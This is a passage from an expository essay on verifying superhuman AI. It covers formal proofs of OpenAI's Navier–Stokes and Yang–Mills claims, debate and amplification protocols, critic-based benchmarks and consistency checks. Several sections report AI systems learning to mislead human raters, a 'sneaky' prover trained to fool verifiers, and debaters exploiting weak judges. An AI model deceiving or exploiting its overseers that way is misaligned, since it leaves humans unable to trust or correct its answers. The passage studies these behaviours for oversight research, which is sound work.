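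They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². The claim follows because *x* + 1 is not negative when *x* is at least −1, and a square is never negative. Anyone who saw only the written proof and was told that its Lean version had passed would think the written proof was sound.

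A translator of this sort keeps trying Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem. It never compares the code with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, a faithful translation will fail, so the translator can succeed only by finding a different proof.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. One mismatch concerns a function *F* on a two-dimensional surface and a second function, *N*⁻¹*F*, whose rate of change in a particular direction is *F*. Write ‖*G*‖ᵣ for the largest size that *G* or any of its derivatives up to the *r*th reaches. The two bounds are:

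- In the paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- In the Lean code: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

*C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that don't depend on *F*. For example, the paper's bound on the second function up to its 2nd derivatives uses the first 6 derivatives of *F*, while the Lean version uses the first 7. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and proving it doesn't prove the paper's bound.

Both proofs treat *F* as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the mismatch comes from how they add up those waves. With four extra derivatives, the contribution of a wave of frequency *k* shrinks like 1/*k*³, and with five it shrinks like 1/*k*⁴. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near *k* grows in proportion to *k*, so the total stays finite as long as each contribution shrinks faster than 1/*k*². Four derivatives are therefore enough, so the paper's bound looks right and the Lean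 proof uses more derivatives than it needs.

So this mismatch is not an error in the paper, but it does show that the Lean code doesn't check the paper line by line. In a second, larger mismatch, the Lean code reaches a different bound on the fluid's pressure by a different argument, and the paper's bound doesn't follow from the Lean code's bound.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they say that it does not faithfully translate the paper, so mathematicians should review the paper's argument as they would any other. They do not say that the argument is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

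Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide for every mathematical text whether a faithful translation exists. The difficulty comes from definitions that may refer to nothing, like the smallest whole number that is not a sum of two others. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still compare one lemma with one piece of code, as they did. They describe checking by hand as delicate and very slow, but when they asked GPT-6 Astra about the first mismatch, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes.

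### Yang–Mills and the question of what was proved

The formal statement caused more trouble in OpenAI's next large claim. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. The prize problem is to prove that the theory exists, meaning its equations define a consistent quantum theory, and that it has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of existence only.

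The written proof has 1,147 pages, and the Lean version has about a million lines. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists, Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones, and whether the code agreed with the written proof. They did not set out to follow every step.

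On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied, though Mint reports that they also wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the long written proof. This is a reasonable division of labour, since the kernel had checked a million lines that no committee could read, and the physicists judged the question it could not settle.

In a later statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The formal statement of the existence problem in *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* had been even weaker. It tied the theory to Yang–Mills so loosely that a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy it.

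Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects that OpenAI claimed more than it had proved. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, he complained that the October announcement did not explain what "existence" meant. Once the Lean code was public, he made the objection more precise by quoting *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official description of the problem. The passage he quotes excludes existence proofs by compactness alone, unless other methods also establish properties of the result, such as the mass gap. He says this excludes OpenAI's proof.

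A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations stays within bounds. It follows that some of them approach a limit, but not that all of them approach the same one. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays between 0 and 1, but its odd-numbered terms have the limit 0 and its even-numbered terms have the limit 1. In the same way, a proof might establish that a limiting theory exists without showing whether it is the only one or what it is like. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that, according to the paper accompanying the proof, the limit has not been shown to be unique.

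If Woit has read the official description of the prize problem correctly, OpenAI has not solved the existence half, although its theorem may still be true and valuable. The committee, which includes one of the two people who wrote the description, judged that the proof does establish existence. The other, Edward Witten, called the result a very important milestone but thought a proof of the mass gap was probably still far off. None of these disagreements is about whether a step in the proof is valid, so running the Lean code again would not settle them.

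Woit is harsher about a related claim, that OpenAI had found a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles. He points out that the proposed model has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses.

Many people criticised the committee for initially withholding the written proof. On 25 November it released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. It also reported that the submission did not properly credit earlier work. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and checking its steps would not reveal missing credit.

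### What people still have to judge

When Hales submitted his proof, referees had to worry about every line. With a formal proof, people mostly have to check the statement and the definitions it uses. For the Navier–Stokes problem, these cover a few pages of standard calculus, but for Yang–Mills, five leading physicists needed about two weeks to check them and had to invent new tests. People also have to check that the theorem matches what its promoters announce, and somebody has to explain the proof so that others can learn from it.

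The engineer could benefit from this more than most people, because her software is already written in a formal language and a formal proof can establish claims like "it never enters this state." If her AI system supplied such a proof, she could study the statement it proves instead of reading the sixty pages.

The statement might be that the software disconnects a power line whenever the measured load goes above 500 megawatts. Suppose the proof is valid, but the sensor freezes at 400. The real load could then rise to 700 without the software disconnecting the line, and the theorem would still be true. To prevent this, the engineer has to know that sensors can freeze and notice that the statement refers to the measured load, just as the person buying an air conditioner has to think of the replacement air before she can ask about it.

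Park recommends that AI systems state the claims that important decisions depend on in a form a machine can check, but acknowledges that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist quoted by Head Topics, makes a similar point about physics. In the Yang–Mills case, the theory was known and the criteria were written down. To unite gravity with quantum mechanics, physicists would first have to choose the right principles, and they have no agreed statement for a program to prove.

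Most decisions are more like choosing a drug than proving a theorem. Suppose one drug cures 60% of patients in a trial and another cures 50%. It is easy to prove that 60 is more than 50, but the doctor wants to know whether the 60% applies to a woman of 85 with kidney disease, how reliable the trial was and whether she would accept the side effects. An AI system might raise the kidney disease before the doctor thought of it, but no formal proof can establish that the list of relevant facts is complete.

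## Using AI critics and debates to help a human judge

A second AI system, rewarded for finding what the first one left out, might also raise the kidney disease. The doctor would then only have to check the objection against the patient's notes. Researchers have built several methods on this idea, each of which turns a question too large for a person to settle into one small enough that she can.

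### Breaking up a question

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person who can't answer a question divides it into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the combined answer until it can answer the original question directly, and people can use it to work on larger questions.

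Suppose someone can compare two holiday destinations at a time and wants the best of 64. She can ask a system for the best of each half of the list and compare the two winners. The system handles each half in the same way, and after five levels of halving it only has to compare pairs. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a similar method, factored cognition, in which a person divides a task into parts she can each do in a manageable time. Both methods require someone to see how to divide the question.

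When no person can find a subtle flaw in an answer, an AI critic may be able to point it out so that a human judge recognises it. But the criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) therefore proposed letting two AI systems argue until a human judge can decide between them.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who decided before Alice's objection would not have thought of the passport, and one who decided before Bob's reply would not have known about the express service. The debate never mentions the beaches or the weather, because each debater pursues only the point most likely to win. Even with 64 destinations,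 two statements could be enough, because if Alice named any place but the best, Bob could name a better one.

Debate works only if, as Irving and colleagues claim, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say experiments must show where this is true.

### From 1,024 steps to one

Debate could also settle arguments too long to read. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, and someone could establish this in 1,024 steps by testing every number. Suppose Alice claims there are 173.

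1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. The correct numbers are 97 up to 512 and 75 above it. Hers must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong. She says 98 and 75.
2. Bob disputes the 98. Alice has to divide it between the numbers up to 256 and those from 257 to 512. The correct numbers are 54 and 43. She says 54 and 44.
3. Bob disputes the 44, and they continue in the same way. Each round halves the disputed range, so after ten rounds only one number is left.
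4. Suppose it is 511. Alice has to claim that 511 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 7 × 73.

The judge has done ten small additions and tested one number. If she had tested ten numbers at random instead, she would have had about a 1% chance of picking 511. An argument a thousand times as long would need only ten more rounds. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have lost no matter which half he disputed.

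The judge has not checked the other 1,023 numbers, though, and she doesn't understand why there are 172 primes. She relies on Bob being motivated and able to expose any error Alice makes. Halving the disagreement therefore doesn't achieve the more ambitious hope for debate described in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that whenever people rely on an answer, a human will have fully understood why it is correct.

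### What ideal debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues also worked out which questions a judge could, in theory, answer with the help of debate. A judge who can only run a fast method on the question itself can answer the questions in P. If an AI system may give her one statement to check, such as the haulier's list of crates, she can answer those in NP. If she hears a debate in which the number of statements grows as some fixed power of the question's size, she can answer every question in PSPACE. This is the set of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

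One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. She can if there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that, and so on, she wins. We can write every problem in PSPACE in this form:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Here *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses *x*₀, *x*₂ and so on, while Bob chooses the statements in between. *H* is the judge's fast method, and a result of 1 means Alice wins. If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob says; otherwise, Bob can always stop her. In the Go example, the debate is a game, and even a novice can count the score at the end.

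The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best statement, and that the judge never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal guarantees usually rely on an efficient algorithm to do the checking, whereas a person may make mistakes when checking. Its own guarantees therefore depend on two error rates that have to be supplied for each application: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person gets the check wrong.

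Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also note that halving fails for processes that involve chance. A dishonest debater could describe a thousand coin tosses that all came up heads. Each toss would be plausible on its own, so the judge would find nothing wrong with whichever one she checked.

### When nobody can find the mistake

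Real debaters have limited computing power, which causes a serious problem. Suppose Alice claims that a certain number of more than 600 digits is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob can show that she is wrong with a quick test that doesn't find the factors. One such test uses the fact that if *p* is an odd prime, 2^(*p*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 9, we get 2⁸ = 256, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 9, so 9 is not prime. Tests based on the same idea work on enormous numbers.

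But now Alice divides the possible factors into two halves and claims that neither half contains one. Bob knows that one of these claims is false. To say which, he would have to know roughly where the smaller factor is, and nobody has a practical method of factoring such a number, so he would have to guess the correct half about a thousand times in a row. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so reading her thoughts wouldn't help.

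In this example Bob could still explain the quick test to the judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported the same problem in human debates about physics questions, but saw no similar solution there. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looked reasonable. The honest debater was sure that the argument contained a mistake but could not find it. Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated.

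The judge can't side with whoever says "there must be a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. Knowing that most steps are sound doesn't help much either, because if each of 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is about 37%. Amplification has the same weakness, since someone may divide a question into parts that the AI system can't answer.

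Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or if it still holds despite a few flaws. They also pointed out that people and machines learn some things from step-by-step reasoning and others by generalising from many examples. Debate was designed for the first kind of knowledge. The pigeons that learned to recognise cancer had the second kind.

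### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts, and a person settles the last one.

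Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of her large number into four ranges and claims that none contains the smaller factor. Bob gives each claim a 75% chance of being true. One claim is false, but Alice doesn't know which, so she can't show that any of his estimates is unreasonable. If she picks one at random, it is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate was only 25 percentage points too low. If she hides the mistake again at the next level, his error will probably be only about 6 points. Alice gains little from such small errors, and she also loses because Bob rated her original claim as almost certainly false.

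An honest Alice has a different problem, because Bob can give low probabilities to true claims. She can beat him if she can answer every question that her division of the argument raises, and if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each part has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a *ρε* probability of being wrong, where *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is.

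For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. In the worst case, ten are always wrong and each of the 40 has a one in four chance of being among them, so the conclusion is certain to fail and *ρ* is 4. In a chain of 60 steps that are all necessary, *ρ* is 60. If each step had a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two were ever wrong together, the conclusion would fail 60% of the time.

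The protocol therefore suits arguments that combine many pieces of evidence better than long chains of deduction, for which formal proof is available. It rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. They compare it to code review, where a reviewer who can't find a bug may still refuse to approve a program until enough tests support it.

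The guarantees also have practical limits. The computing power Bob may need grows like 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each division, so the factor is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1 ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1) when the argument has *d* levels, on a scale where the last round is worth at most 1. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, a weak training signal. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and fixed the error.

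### Experiments with human judges

The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. One group saw only the story, a second also saw short quotations chosen to support each of two answers, and a third saw the story, the quotations and written arguments for both answers. People did best with the quotations but no arguments, and worst with only the story.

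Those arguments included no rebuttals, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* and allowed judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges with the story and quotations answered 74.8% of the questions correctly. Those who also read arguments and rebuttals answered 72.2% correctly, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

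Debate did better when the judges could not read the story at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people who had read a science fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. They could prove that a quotation was genuine, but could reveal less than 2% of the story in each round. The judge could question them and decided when to end the debate. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

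Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Judges nearly always began close to 50–50, so they must have learned a lot from the debates. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped too soon. But the study had only 19 participants, most of them university debaters, and debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

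Later experiments used stronger AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judges. Both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on tasks with no hidden text, the judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

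In the newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Following Rahman and colleagues (2025), they grouped participants by their existing beliefs, so that about half began with a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

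Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The improvement with debate is real but modest, since random guessing would be right half the time, and the two final scores are fairly close for groups of about a hundred people.

Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted the votes in small groups by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% sure were right three times in four, but little more than a quarter of judgements were that confident.

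People are too slow and expensive to judge every debate, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues found that debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Judges on AI panels also tended to follow the majority. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than those in an incorrect minority.

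### What the judges were missing

Most of these judges lacked information. Anyone who had read the science fiction story could have followed the reasoning about it, and anyone can understand the claim that supersonic aircraft exist. The lack of information was partly deliberate. In 2018 few AI systems were better than people at anything worth debating, so Irving and colleagues suggested replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving debaters information that the judge could not see.

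The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether debate would help a person judge a pattern of reasoning she has never met. The physics debates came closer to testing this, because the judges had to follow the physics as well as learn facts, and those were the debates in which obfuscated arguments appeared.

Irving and colleagues give an example of how a judge might settle a disagreement without understanding the subject. Two debaters disagree about a step in a proof thousands of pages long. They agree that "the free functor" is the left adjoint of "the forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that nothing has more than one left adjoint, but they disagree about whether it follows that there is only one free functor. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that it does.

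But this works only because the last step has a familiar form. Irving and colleagues worry about arguments that use a kind of reasoning the judge has not accepted. To rely on that reasoning, a debater would first have to convince her that it is sound, which might be impossible.

The mammogram problem shows both possibilities. Suppose an honest debater says that a woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having cancer, and a dishonest one says 80%. If the honest debater recites Bayes's rule, many judges will side with his opponent. If he instead counts women and shows that only 8 of the 103 with positive results have cancer, he will probably win. If his case depended on a pattern of reasoning that nobody had found a way to restate, he might lose even though he was right.

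Researchers could test this by giving judges all the facts and a problem that people usually get wrong. In the department-store problem, for example, one debater could say that the store is fullest in minute 8 and the other could say minute 13. The honest debater would only have to point out that more people entered than left between those two minutes. Debate should help here, because one easily checked fact settles which answer is right. A five-way interaction, which people have to consider all at once, would be a harder and more informative test.

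### Winning the judge over

A judge can also change her mind without becoming better informed. Developers commonly train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct, this training rewards both. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people with limited time to evaluate answers to reading questions and programming problems. After being trained on people's ratings, the systems were no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often.

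AI systems have also become very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A system can change what people believe or give without helping them find the truth, so an engineer who felt convinced after talking to such a system would have learned little about her power grid.

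Debate is meant to solve this problem by having an equally persuasive opponent argue the other side, and there is some evidence that it can. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate. Michael and colleagues found signs that in debate, more skilled debaters make judges more accurate. When judges reached the wrong verdict after consulting a human expert, the expert had kept the relevant evidence from them in 52% of cases, which is harder to do when an opponent can quote it.

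An opposing debater may not be enough to protect a judge who has a weakness that only a dishonest debater can use. For example, if people want to believe something false, the honest debater has to overcome that preference while the dishonest one benefits from it. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge made debaters more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another experiment, debate training reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method.

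According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues (2025) compared oversight in four games, including debate. For a given difference in strength, debate gave the weaker side the best chance of overseeing the stronger one. But the weaker side's chance fell in every game as the stronger side improved.

### Training systems to write checkable solutions

Instead of helping people with difficult solutions, developers can train AI systems to write easier ones. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained three models together:

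- A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
- A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
- A "sneaky" prover earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

As training continued, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. This is encouraging because the training used only the small verifier, yet the benefit carried over to people. But people also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training made that prover better at deceiving them. Someone reading a solution would need to know which prover had written it.

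Most adults could also have solved the problems with more time. The experiment shows that training can make familiar reasoning quicker to check, but it doesn't show that training can help with reasoning that people can't follow however much time they have.

### Ruling on a single claimed error

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses critics more modestly, to compare AI systems on problems that people can't mark. Tests normally need an answer key. In the paper's method, called critique-resilient benchmarking, an answer counts as correct if no critic can produce convincing evidence of a specific mistake, such as a line of algebra that doesn't follow or a counterexample to a claimed result.

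The method works as follows:

1. One model writes a question and answers it. If any other model finds a real mistake in the answer, or shows that the question makes no sense, the researchers discard the question.
2. Another model answers the question, and the author either accepts its answer or claims a specific error.
3. The two models can debate the claim, and a panel of other models votes on it.
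4. If the panel disagrees, human experts decide whether the claimed error is real.

Critics may also object that an answer is too obscure to check. If the judges agree, the answerer loses, so a model can't win by writing a long answer that the judges can't follow.

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question for each area and the other seven answered it, giving 352 questions and 2,464 answers. The human experts needed only about 90 hours. The resulting scores agreed well with those from ordinary mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 means an identical order.

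The rankings also barely changed when weak models replaced the human experts. Even GPT-3.5, by far the worst at answering the questions, mostly agreed with people about whether a claimed error was real. This is some of the best evidence that a judge can assess claimed mistakes in work she could not have produced. The human experts' performance is harder to interpret because they all had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science, could skip questions outside their competence, and could use AI systems to help them understand the problem.

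An upheld objection shows that an answer is wrong, but critics can miss errors, so an answer with no upheld objection may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by checking whether any of these remaining answers contradicted each other, since at least one answer in a contradictory pair must be wrong. They found 160 contradictions among 3,779 pairs, and hardly any between answers from the strongest models. But this method can't detect a mistake that every model makes, because the wrong answers would agree.

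The method also depends on mistakes leaving evidence that a person can check. This is often true of mathematics and software, but Marro and colleagues warn against using the method for subjects such as ethics or policy, where people dispute what counts as an error.

Critics could help the engineer because she could test what they found. If a critic produced a sequence of inputs that put her control software into the dangerous state, she could run the software on those inputs and see that the original "no" was wrong, without reading any of the sixty pages. If the critics found nothing, she would need to know how often they had found such sequences in other programs known to have one.

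## Judging a system by its results, consistency and record

The critics' past success rate would be evidence about the engineer's software even if she understood none of their work. People use such evidence to choose a doctor or a mechanic. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how much it can help a novice who hears two experts contradict each other on a subject she can't judge. She can consider their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about human experts, and some of this evidence is much weaker when the expert is a superhuman system.

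### Five reasons to trust an expert

A novice can rarely follow an expert's argument well enough to judge it directly. Goldman thinks she may still learn something from watching two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. They are an even poorer sign in AI systems, which reply fluently to almost anything. A debate between two systems helps more if it leads to a point the judge can check.

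Agreement between experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an AI system calls 90% of safe programs safe, but also 30% of unsafe ones, and the engineer thought her program was equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the system calls her program safe, the probability that it is safe rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If a second system with the same error rates makes its mistakes independently and agrees, the probability rises to 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.09), or 90%. But if the second system is a copy that always agrees with the first, the probability stays at 75%.

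Goldman doesn't think a novice can assume that experts are independent, since people in the same field often share influences. Similarly, AI models from different companies may share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text.

Credentials depend on agreement too, because experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts already accept. An examination can show that an AI system has reached the level of its examiners, but the examiners can't mark answers beyond them.

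An expert's interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. People can be equally cautious about a company's claims for its own AI system. The system itself is harder to assess, because its training may have favoured answers that please users, and nobody can look this up as they would a drug study's funding.

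Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. His example is the prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today only a specialist can tell whether this is right, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have expertise, even if nobody else understands her method.

This argument works just as well for a superhuman system, and it is why people trust Go and chess programs, whose results are clear. Goldman adds that people can extend their trust from proven experts to those whom the experts trained. That is riskier with AI, because a new version of a system may differ from the last in ways nobody has tested.

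### Answers that can't all be right

Judging a system by its track record requires known outcomes. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a way to look for mistakes when the outcomes aren't known, which is to ask the system several questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, Argentina can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through.

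Each check consists of a relation *P* between questions and a relation *Q* between answers. If the questions *x*₁, *x*₂, … satisfy *P*, their correct answers must satisfy *Q*. A system *f* fails the check if its answers *f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), … to such questions don't satisfy *Q*. At least one answer is then wrong, though the check doesn't show which. The person running the check has to understand both relations but doesn't have to know any of the correct answers.

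Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source program that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They compared pairs of positions that should have the same rating:

| Positions compared | Ratings that differed by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|
| A board without pawns, before and after turning or reflecting it | 0.6% |
| Before and after the move that Leela itself recommends | 0.2% |
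| Before and after the only legal move | 0.05% |
| A position and the same position with White and Black swapped | 0.01% |

Large differences were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had made that move, Leela put the chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions made failures only three to seven times rarer. A search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Even a beginner could have caught these mistakes by comparing Leela's evaluations.

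Fluri and colleagues also tested the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasts that nobody could yet check. They called an inconsistency strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's answers were strongly inconsistent in about 11% of cases when the researchers asked about an event and its opposite, and in about 13% when they reworded a question. Its answers strongly violated Bayes's rule in 59% of cases. Under this rule, the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of B times the probability of A given B, because both products are the probability that A and B both happen.

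The method also works for decisions that have no agreed right answer. When GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, it refused bail to 78 whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse.

The engineer could run similar checks. If her AI system's answer is that no input can put the software into the dangerous state, that answer must stay the same when she limits the inputs to a smaller range or renames every variable. A different answer would reveal a mistake without her reading any of the sixty pages.

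### What a consistent forecaster can still get wrong

Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.6 and "A or B" a probability of 0.4. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because "A or B" happens whenever A does and so can't be less probable than A. Another forecaster gives 0.5 to A and 0.5 to not-A. These add up to 1, as they should, but the forecaster may be answering 0.5 to every question, in which case we learn nothing about A from the forecast.

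*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses ten rules, which makes it easier to catch a forecaster who always answers 0.5. Such a forecaster passes the rule for "A or B" but fails the rule for conditional probabilities. Multiplying 0.5 for A by 0.5 for B given A gives 0.25, but the forecaster's answer for "A and B" is 0.5.

Someone can satisfy every rule of consistency and still be completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, which is perfectly consistent but useless as a forecast.

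Andrews and Sarkar measure inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. In one case, a model gave a stock's return a 0.4000 chance of falling in one range, a 0.3833 chance of falling in the next, and a 0.8167 chance of falling in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. At these odds, a person could bet on each separate range and against the combined range. If each winning bet paid out a third of a unit, they would make about 0.011 units whatever happened.

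Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked. It tended to be higher when the questions had more logical connections, and irrelevant details in a question could increase it tenfold. More consistent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found a similar link, though its strength varied greatly from rule to rule. They attribute part of the link to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

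Some tests find little inconsistency. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two consistency measures that compared possible outcomes of the same event. Models may be more consistent about closely related outcomes than about questions asked in separate sessions, as Andrews and Sarkar's were.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews evidence that training can also make models more consistent. But if developers train a system to pass a check, passing it becomes weaker evidence that the system is accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster to satisfy particular rules, it did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other rules.

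In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved both consistency and accuracy by training a small model to reconcile related forecasts from a GPT-5.1 system after reading the reasoning behind them. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and lowered the Brier score by 9%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Without the reasoning, the score fell by less than 3%. Another language model, with no special training, removed all the inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse. Since forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, consistency checks are better at exposing a bad system than at confirming a good one.

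### A hundred trials without a failure

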